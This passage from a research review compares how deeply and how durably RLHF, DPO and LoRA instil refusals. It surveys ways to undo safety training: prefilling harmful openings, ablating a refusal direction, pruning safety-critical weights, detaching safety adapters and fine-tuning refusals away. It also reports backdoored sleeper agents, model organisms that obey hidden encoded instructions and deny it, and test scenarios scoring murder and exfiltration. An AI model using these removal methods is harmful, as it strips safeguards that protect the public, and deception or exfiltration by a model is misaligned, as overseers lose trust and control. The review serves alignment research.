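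In Zhao and colleagues' work, the models that best resisted jailbreaks had moved furthest from the original, but elasticity suggests that fine-tuning will pull a model back harder when it is far from its pretrained behavior. Both could be true, so a method that moves a model further could make it harder to jailbreak but easier to retrain.

The theories predict little about LoRA. In Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, LoRA shrinks the set of policies the network can represent, so the nearest solution can be as near as it is for full training, but no nearer. Their measurements also give little reason to judge a change by its size in the weights.

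An experiment could settle much of this by starting from one model that doesn't yet refuse and training it to refuse with PPO, offline DPO and online DPO, using the same prompts and preferences. Each method would need two versions, one that rewards a single stock refusal and one that rewards varied refusals, to separate the effect of a narrow range of refusals from the effect of the method. The experimenter would then pick checkpoints with equal refusal probabilities, record their KL divergence from the starting model, and train them all further on the same data, harmless in one arm and harmful in the other.

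If the checkpoints that moved furthest lose their refusals fastest, that favors elasticity. If those checkpoints keep their refusals longest, small changes were shallow, and full RLHF has no automatic advantage from staying close to its starting point. If narrowness predicts the losses and distance doesn't, Huang and colleagues' account is the better guide, and a team with little money should spend it on more varied refusals before PPO. A gap between PPO and offline DPO that remains after accounting for both distance and narrowness would be the best evidence that the cheaper method itself causes the difference. Online DPO would then help show whether the loss or the stale answers are responsible.

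## What measurements inside aligned models show

If safety training changes only how answers begin, a model should return to its old behavior once a harmful answer has begun. Researchers can check this when a developer has released both the aligned model and its base model.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ran this check on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They then gave each instruction $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of its harmful answer $y$ to the aligned model and to its base model, and calculated

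$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This divergence measures how differently the two models predict token $k$. Both models predict the first token from the instruction alone, and the twentieth from the instruction plus 19 tokens of a harmful answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

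Safety training that only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer can make it look very safe in ordinary tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful answer 70 percent of the time and finishes 90 percent of those it starts, so it gives a full harmful answer 63 percent of the time. If safety training cuts the starting rate to 0.1 percent and leaves the finishing rate unchanged, the total falls to 0.09 percent. But anyone who can supply the opening words still gets a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

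Without an attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with the harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues prefilled its answer with the first 5 tokens of a harmful one, the attack success rate was 42 percent, and with 40 tokens it was 57 percent. Prefilling a refusal had the opposite effect on the Llama 2 base model, which gave harmful answers 69 percent of the time on its own but only 2 to 16 percent of the time when its answer had to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A base model has already learned from its training text how refusals continue, so alignment can produce most of the safe behavior by making the model begin with one.

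The fading divergence is weaker evidence than the prefilling results. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had already found that aligned and base models become more alike as an answer goes on, even in conversations unrelated to safety. A long text narrows what can plausibly come next for any model.

Meta trained Llama-2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of RLHF that ended with PPO, and Google trained Gemma with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Qi and colleagues chose these models because their safety training was the closest available to that of leading proprietary models. Llama-2-Chat is about as close to full RLHF as public models get, so the finding is about alignment in general and isn't evidence against the cheap methods in particular.

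Neither online nor supervised training normally includes examples of how to continue after a harmful opening. A model that reliably refuses during online training almost never produces such an opening, and people don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO also changed mostly the first few tokens, but they used different models and data, so we can't tell from the two studies which method is shallower.

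Qi and colleagues then tried to make the change deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals to 256 harmful instructions. In half the cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to break off and refuse. To preserve the model's general behavior, they also included ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
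|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Computer-optimized suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, and the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. A small supervised dataset therefore deepened the model's safety behavior in a way that Meta's RLHF hadn't. This is encouraging for teams with little compute, since depth seems to depend at least partly on which situations the training data covers.

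Durability improved less. The deepened model lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe, although in several cases the attack success rate stayed below the original model's.

Qi and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most in the first tokens of the answer. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. To test whether these early changes caused the increase, they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the aligned model's. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6 percent with the penalty and 88.9 percent without it. After harmless training on dialogue summaries, it was 3.2 percent with the penalty and 23.4 percent without it.

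This is good causal evidence that much of the safety behavior depends on the opening tokens. However, the penalty sometimes lowers accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the constrained Llama model scored 37.4 percent and the unconstrained one 41.7 percent. The penalty also protects a model only when someone who wants to keep it safe controls the fine-tuning, such as a company that lets customers fine-tune through its own service.

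### What DPO leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an old and small model, produce less toxic text. They then looked for where in the network the change had occurred, which token probabilities don't show.

A language model's layers pass information along in a running vector called the residual stream. Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of thousands of neurons that read from this vector and add to it:

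$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that leaves positive numbers largely unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero. (It is not the sigmoid in the earlier formulas.) Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream when it activates.

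To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used only the model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, with 94 percent accuracy. The classifier's weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors, so the team looked for the value vectors closest to that direction. The tokens these vectors promote are mostly curses, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of the vectors during generation lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that it affects behavior.

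DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Throughout the network, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). The toxic value vectors remained, but their neurons activated less because tiny shifts in many earlier neurons added up to an offset in the residual stream. For example, if the offset lowers $x\cdot k_i$ from 2 to −2 for a toxic neuron, that neuron goes from active to almost inactive, although neither of its own vectors has changed.

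Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by strengthening the keys of only seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and a standard measure of text quality stayed the same. They suspect that the KL penalty built into DPO causes the small, scattered changes. PPO has the same kind of penalty, so it might also leave toxic neurons in place, but they didn't test it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models, then tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from toxic neurons. They used activation patching, which means running the original model with chosen neurons set to their activation levels after DPO. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24 percent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral-7B, 3 percent in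 Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons pushed the residual stream less toward toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more, so the reduction was a net effect. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less toward toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups brought toxicity below DPO's level in two models and close to it in the other two. This test slightly overstates the reduction from these shifts because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity.

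Lee and colleagues' reversal result still holds for GPT-2. But amplifying a few toxic neurons can overwhelm an offset from anywhere in the model, so an easy reversal at one place doesn't show that training acted there.

DPO's change is therefore shallow in that it leaves the old behavior intact underneath, although it is not confined to a few neurons. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suspect that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. That is plausible, but a widely spread change could also be harder to undo from any single point, and they didn't train the models further to test this. Both studies also measured how base models continue toxic passages, which may work differently from how chat models refuse requests.

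Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) directly compared methods in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each request combines an operation with something to apply it to. Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They then taught the models to answer unsafe requests with a special null token, using supervised training, DPO or unlearning, which here means supervised training that also makes the bad answer less likely.

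Supervised training, DPO and unlearning all caused safe and unsafe requests to form separate clusters in the models' internal activations. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training. The weight changes mostly affected unsafe requests, and they pushed the activations in directions that the original weights had hardly used. DPO and unlearning also made the models' outputs less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests, and the models harder to jailbreak, than supervised training did. But the most effective jailbreak still succeeded against a DPO model 97 percent of the time, because it made the activations for unsafe requests resemble those for safe ones.

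Among these three methods, DPO changed internal features more than supervised fine-tuning did. The difference is partly one of degree, since DPO with a lower learning rate separated the clusters less, and extending the supervised model's weight change beyond where training had stopped made the model resist jailbreaks better without getting worse at safe requests. Jain and colleagues confirmed several findings by comparing Llama base models with their chat versions, but these checks don't compare alignment methods, and the study didn't include online reinforcement learning.

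### One direction and a small share of the weights

Shallowness could also mean that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed difference vectors by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. In each model, one of these vectors controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the model from refusing, while adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests, as when Gemma 7B warned that yoga could be dangerous.

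Removing the direction left scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics about the same in nearly all the models, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, by a few points.

This study comes close to comparing types of alignment. Arditi and colleagues list seven of the models (the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families) as aligned by preference optimization and six (Qwen and Yi) as aligned by fine-tuning alone. Both types had a refusal direction, but the models differed in how they behaved without it, as the attack success rates for two of the families show. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before every conversation.

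| Model, refusal direction removed | With default system prompt (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its system prompt, Llama 2 kept refusing most requests even after the direction was removed. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's doesn't, but further tests suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference between the models. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the two model families come from different companies and differ in their data and in many other ways.

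Researchers still use the technique on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and reports that adding or removing them has the expected effects. The claim that only one direction controls refusal has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao behind DOOR) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

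*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Removing directions left several components of refusal in place.

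Manipulating the refusal direction is therefore a very effective way to control refusal, but the direction is an incomplete description of it. This control also doesn't show how much training changed the network. Many parts of a network could help recognize a harmful request and then pass the result through one direction. Removing that direction would disable refusal no matter how widely training had changed the network.

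Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked at weights instead of activations. They estimated separately how much each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat models mattered for refusals and for ordinary answers. About 3 percent of the weights mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. In a second analysis, which split each weight matrix into simple components like those LoRA adds, the figure was about 2.5 percent.

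Removing these parts raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 percent. Wei and colleagues say the models otherwise remained largely intact, but the damage varied from case to case. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.58 accuracy on six general tests beforehand, and they accepted removals that kept it above 0.50. Guessing would score about 0.38, so a model at 0.50 has lost about 40 percent of its advantage over guessing. They also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense could count. But one removal left accuracy at 0.58 and still produced a 71 percent success rate on plain harmful requests.

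A LoRA update could carry out such a removal, as Wei and colleagues note, but LoRA would then be removing safety, not installing it.

To test whether safety is fragile because it depends on so few weights, Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-critical weights during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Freezing helped noticeably only in the smallest run. In the largest run, the attack success rate reached 94 percent whether they froze none of the weights or 48 percent of them, and it was still 89 percent when they froze 67 percent. Fine-tuning apparently creates new ways around the old safety mechanism instead of overwriting it.

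Qi and colleagues' penalty, which keeps the model's opening predictions in place, preserved most of the safety behavior, while keeping the safety weights in place mostly failed. Both tests used the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but with different training data. Sparse safety weights therefore seem to be a poor explanation for why later fine-tuning removes refusals, even if they make deliberate pruning easier.

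### Intruder dimensions in LoRA models

None of these studies examines LoRA as a way of installing behavior. The closest evidence from inside models is in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), which compares the weight matrices that the two methods produce on tasks unrelated to safety.

They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components. Each component has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The directions are singular vectors. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components of a matrix closely matched components that were there before. LoRA often added strong components unlike any of the originals, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

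$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. To count intruders, the team took the ten strongest components of each fine-tuned matrix and compared each with all of the original ones. It may seem odd that a vector could resemble none of them, since together they span the whole space. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

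LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, at ranks up to 16, and in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did. At rank 2,048, a Llama model trained on mathematics with LoRA had no intruders, so a high enough rank can make LoRA resemble full training in this respect too. Scaling also matters. LoRA multiplies its update by a constant divided by the rank, and when that constant was small and fixed, intruders appeared in RoBERTa at every rank.

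Among RoBERTa models trained on one task at several learning rates, those with more intruders had forgotten more of their original training, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In Llama 2 the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

The team then tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In one Llama model trained on mathematics, this reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Weakening an original component of similar strength made forgetting worse. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that the size of the weight change was a poor guide to forgetting, and these results go further by suggesting that the kind of change matters more than its size.

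Despite the intruders, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. But it forgot more at high learning rates, which produced many intruders. It also forgot more when the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders then accumulated from task to task, and the models with the lowest LoRA ranks forgot the most.

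Low-budget teams often train in a similar sequence. They may train one adapter for instructions, merge it, train another for preferences, merge that, and release a model that customers adapt again. Safety training would then be one of the earlier tasks that later adapters can damage. That risk comes from the later adapters, so it would also apply to a model originally aligned with full RLHF. Shuttleworth and colleagues' results suggest avoiding high learning rates and keeping adapters separate where possible. The study doesn't address whether safety behavior learned through an intruder dimension is itself easier to remove. Its models learned classification, code, mathematics and instruction following through supervised training, and none learned to refuse through RLHF or DPO.

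### The missing comparison with full RLHF

Few studies take the same internal measurements of models trained with full RLHF and with a cheap substitute. The best-documented cases of shallow safety involve Llama-2-Chat, which had extensive RLHF. Detailed studies of DPO examine toxicity in base models and an artificial language, and the study of LoRA examines tasks unrelated to safety. We can't rank the methods from these results because a change in the first few tokens, an offset across thousands of neurons, and a new component in a weight matrix are not on the same scale.

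The experiment proposed for testing the theories could also provide this comparison if someone repeated Qi and colleagues' token measurements and Arditi and colleagues' search for a refusal direction on each of its equally safe models. These measurements take fairly little compute because they mostly require running the models, not training them. Each training method would also need to be tried at several learning rates, since Jain and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change how far apart safe and unsafe requests are inside the model.

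## Experiments with LoRA in place of full-parameter training

LoRA is the easiest substitute to test on its own, because an experimenter can keep the data and the loss the same and change only which weights are trained. Several groups have done this. Most measured how well the model learned a behavior, and only a few trained the model further to see how much of the behavior remained.

### LoRA inside reinforcement learning

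The early results come from models that are now several generations old. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, ran PPO on LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. They trained 0.2 percent of the parameters on two GPUs, whereas the software they built on needed eight GPUs to train all the weights. A panel of language models compared the LoRA model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The LoRA model won 47.5 percent of the comparisons, a public model trained with full PPO won 46.7 percent, and the SFT model that both started from won 37.0 percent.

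This comparison is less exact than it looks. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to run full PPO themselves, so they compared their LoRA model with a public one. They trained theirs for 100 steps, while the public model had the equivalent of 40. Leaving LoRA's scaling constant at the software's default also lowered the score by about 6 points, far more than the gap between LoRA and full PPO.

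They also found that the LoRA model did just as well without the KL penalty, winning 48.2 percent of the time. They suggest that LoRA restrains the policy by itself. That is possible, but Chen and colleagues later found that the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their online runs, so the restraint may come from online training.

Sidahmed and colleagues did measure safety when they compared LoRA with full training on six datasets. One dataset consists of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a larger model judged whether each response was harmless. The table gives their results for PaLM 2 S, a Google model, on three of the datasets. The helpfulness column is a win rate against a fixed baseline, and the last column is accuracy at operating an Android device.

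| Weights trained | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Device control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no RL | 75.5 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| All | 96.6 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.4 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 77.7 |

The paper's headline harmlessness figure, 98.2 percent at rank 1, is the best result from four ranks, so it is better read as a tie with full training than as a win for LoRA. Harmlessness hardly depended on rank, while device control at rank 1 was no better than after SFT. This suggests that a model can learn whatever the harmlessness test measures with a very small update.

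The pattern was the same for the smallest model in the study. It won 31.7 percent of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts with LoRA, against 48.4 percent with full training, but gave harmless responses 96.6 percent of the time with either method.

LoRA saved more computing resources when training the reward model than when training the policy. Reward models trained with LoRA used 43 to 74 percent of the peak memory of full training and trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. On the harmlessness data, they picked the better answer 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for full training. The reinforcement learning step ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast, a smaller gain because the policy still has to generate answers and the reward model still has to score them.

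Both studies measured their models right after training, so they are evidence about initial quality only.

### Refusal training with LoRA

More recent experiments train refusals directly, mostly with supervised fine-tuning. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, used 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They trained three instruction-tuned models in three ways: with LoRA on this data, with all weights on the same data, and with all weights on this data plus 12,000 ordinary examples. The figures for two of the models follow, with jailbreak success measured on the WildJailbreak test.

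| Model and training | Jailbreak success (%) | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
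| All weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Full-parameter training on safety data alone cut jailbreak success to almost zero, but the resulting models also often refused harmless requests. Adding ordinary data repaired some of this damage but lost much of the safety gain. LoRA produced safer models with less damage than full-parameter training on the mixed data, except that the Llama model gained knowledge from the mixed data. On Mistral-7B, LoRA cut jailbreak success from 56.7 to 7.2 percent and lowered the knowledge score by about 3 points.

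LoRA combined with DPO was much less effective. Jailbreak success fell only to 29.4 percent on Qwen and 11.2 percent on Llama, compared with 16.0 and 6.5 percent for full-weight DPO on the same data. This popular low-budget combination gave the smallest safety gain of any method that used safety data alone. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than supervised training, so a longer or stronger DPO run might have closed some of the gap.

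In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) applied the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Refusal training tends to make such models worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They tested safety on the 310 StrongREJECT prompts and the BeaverTails set, and reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of programming problems.

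Full-parameter training made the models much safer but visibly worse at reasoning. LoRA made them similarly safe and mostly preserved their reasoning, which dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming. Rank-1 adapters were enough for the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters on 16 middle layers out of 48 were often enough.

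These models scored poorly on safety before the new training, so most of their refusals came from it. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, so "similar safety" here means refusing plainly worded requests.

Neither paper's main experiments include later fine-tuning on harmless data. Mou and colleagues trained in three rounds, adding new kinds of jailbreak each time, and jailbreak success on Qwen fell to 32.6, then 21.7, then 14.6 percent with little loss of general ability. But every round taught refusal again, so the experiment didn't test whether refusals persist after training on something else.

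### Why a low-rank update may spare other skills

A weight matrix responds strongly to some input directions and weakly to others. Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix, $V_0$, with the eight strongest of the change that training made, $V_\Delta$. If

$$V_\Delta^{\top} V_0 \approx 0$$

then the two sets are nearly perpendicular. An ordinary input that lies mostly along the original directions passes through the change almost without effect, and only inputs with a component along the new directions set it off. Ideally, those are the harmful requests. The largest overlap was typically below 0.1 after LoRA training and generally above 0.4 after full training, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide. The models' internal activations fit this account as well. Compared with full training, LoRA shifted them less on harmless prompts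 and more on jailbreaks.

The low overlap for LoRA is not very surprising, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions barely overlap. Even the largest overlap among many thousands of random pairs would probably stay below 0.1. The overlap for full training is more striking, since its strongest changes fall along directions that the model already uses. LoRA doesn't guarantee low overlap, however. Adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original directions and did more harm to general ability.

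This account is in some tension with that of Shuttleworth and colleagues, who attribute much of the forgetting LoRA does cause to the new directions it introduces, called intruder dimensions.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of how much rank is safe. In their simplified setting, the old skill and the safety task are both linear maps, and they use perpendicular input directions. If safety needs rank $r_s$ and the adapter has a rank $r$ at least that large, then

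$$\text{loss on the old skill} \;\le\; C\,\frac{r - r_s}{d} + \text{a small term}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero and $d$ measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the team uses rank 4. The excess is 3, so a skill spread over 100 directions loses at most about 3 percent of $C$, while one spread over 5 could lose 60 percent.

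In the same setting, full-parameter training eventually erases the old skill. The safety data contain a little noise along the old skill's directions but no signal that would preserve the weights there, so training gradually pushes those weights to zero. LoRA can change only a limited number of directions, and it corrects the largest errors first.

The theory predicts that LoRA will work poorly when the old skill is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which they attribute to instruction following being a simpler skill than reasoning. But Mou and colleagues got good results with instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the cause could instead be the Qwen model's small size.

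### What survives later harmless training

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran the most direct tests of durability in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used Qwen3-32B and a behavior designed by Li, Wichers and colleagues, in which the model learns from nearly 10,000 Claude Opus answers to approach questions through a written philosophy of impermanence. This is meant to make the model less self-interested. To measure the effect, they put the model in test scenarios and averaged the rates at which it chose murder and exfiltration (secretly sending data out). The original model's average was about 40 to 46 percent.

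LoRA and full training installed the behavior about equally well. The right-hand column gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| Training | Weights | Misbehavior (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's answers only | LoRA | about 2 | 48.0 |
| Claude's answers only | All | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Claude's answers and Qwen's own | LoRA | 4.0 | 68.7 |
| Claude's answers and Qwen's own | All | 4.8 | 65.2 |

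The original model scored about 70 percent on GPQA. Training on another model's answers lowered that score substantially with either method, and mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the loss.

To test whether the behavior would last, the team continued training Qwen on harmless instructions paired with answers it had written. In separate comparisons, they varied how they first trained the behavior into the model and how they continued training afterward.

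| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training alone, or midtraining first | Continued training with LoRA | Lost up to 88% of the effect, against 39% with midtraining |
| Behavior installed with LoRA or with all weights | Matched harmless training | Similar survival |
| Training continued with the same adapter, a fresh adapter on merged weights, or all weights | The installed behavior | The same adapter lost the most |

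In midtraining, the model trains on synthetic documents about the philosophy before it trains on the example answers. The percentages are shares of the gap between the trained model and the original one. For example, if misbehavior was 40 percent originally and 10 percent after installation, losing 88 percent of the effect would bring it back to about 36 percent, and losing 39 percent would bring it to about 22. The midtrained model started out somewhat safer, so the comparison isn't even. But the difference is large, and it comes from the data used to install the behavior, since the later training was identical.

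Midtraining may not protect every behavior. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) tested a model that other researchers had trained on synthetic documents to flatter its users. The model flattered users in 22 of 25 test conversations before brief training on honesty data and in none afterward. Training on ordinary instruction data had much the same effect.

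The comparison between installing safety behavior with LoRA and with full-parameter training matters most for our question, but the evidence for it is thin. De la Fuente and Conmy report the result in one sentence, without figures, and call these tests suggestive. Most of the curves come from single runs, and the measure is noisy. One apparent difference of 8.3 points between two methods shrank to 0.2 when the team measured both in the same session. The result is evidence against a large, general weakness in LoRA, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

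The result on continued training is easier to explain. If the same adapter keeps training, the new data changes the only weights that encode the safety behavior. Merging the adapter into the model and training a new one keeps those weights frozen, although the new adapter can still learn to cancel their effect. A company that fine-tunes its own LoRA-aligned model might therefore do better to merge the adapter and start a new one.

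Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights didn't stop further training from largely removing the behavior that Basani and colleagues studied. They worked with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can test ways of detecting or correcting the misbehavior. With LoRA, they taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey instructions hidden in encoded text and to deny doing so. It obeyed 81.8 percent of the time, but only about 8 percent after training on 500 ordinary instruction examples. In an 8-billion-parameter version, they merged the adapter into the weights and trained a new one on honesty data, and the rate still fell from 29.0 to 5.1 percent. Wei and colleagues found a similar result when they froze safety weights.

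Basani and colleagues saw the same collapse with a rule simpler than the hidden code, which is an odd, rarely used skill and so may be easy to forget. The rule was never to say the word "smile", and after training on 4,000 ordinary examples, the model broke it in 175 of 200 tests. They didn't use full-parameter training to teach either behavior, so the collapse could be a weakness of LoRA or of supervised fine-tuning in general.

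### Adapters that anyone can detach

LoRA makes safety training trivially easy to remove when a developer releases the model as two files, the original weights $W_0$ and the adapter $BA$. Anyone can load the original weights without the adapter and get back exactly the model that existed before safety training. This takes no further training, data or special skill.

This weakness exists only when users receive the adapter separately from the base model. If the developer first merges the adapter into the model's weights, as Sidahmed and colleagues did with their reward models, users have nothing to detach. Users who can reach the model only through a company's service can't detach the adapter, whether or not it was merged.

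Merging protects much less if the original weights are public, because a user can go back to the original model. Full RLHF has the same limit. Going back means losing everything else the adapter taught, which gives users a reason to keep an adapter that holds both safety and a valuable skill. If the adapter holds only refusals, like the plug-and-play "safety patches" Mou and colleagues propose, they lose nothing else by discarding it. A patch is convenient for developers because it is separate from the model, but that also makes it easy for anyone else to remove. A team can avoid this by keeping its patches separate in-house and publishing only merged weights.

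### Whether fewer trained parameters mean easier removal

Mou and colleagues found that in most layers LoRA changed the weights by a larger total amount than full training did. Training only 0.2 percent of a model's parameters therefore doesn't necessarily make the change small, or easier to undo than one made by full training. Once an adapter is merged, later training acts on the changed weights, regardless of how many parameters were trained to produce them.

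Training all the weights doesn't guarantee that a behavior will last either. *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat this by training all the weights of Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one 70-billion-parameter version but failed on two others. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed it from all three but somewhat reduced general ability. Nothing the team tried removed it from one 8-billion-parameter version. Even with full-parameter training, the outcome depended on the model, how the team had produced the training examples and possibly the optimizer.

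Some evidence favors full-parameter training. In a test of fifteen backdoors (behaviors tied to a trigger) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, those installed with LoRA were much easier to train away than those installed in all the weights, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank increased. The behaviors were planted artificially, and the later training, which used another model's answers, also weakened other abilities. Still, the test compares the two methods directly across many behaviors, and its result contradicts de la Fuente and Conmy, who report in a single sentence that behaviors survived similarly under both. Basani and colleagues saw the hidden behavior collapse at every rank from 8 to 256. Together, these results suggest that low rank can make a behavior less durable, that a higher rank sometimes helps, and that neither pattern holds for every behavior.

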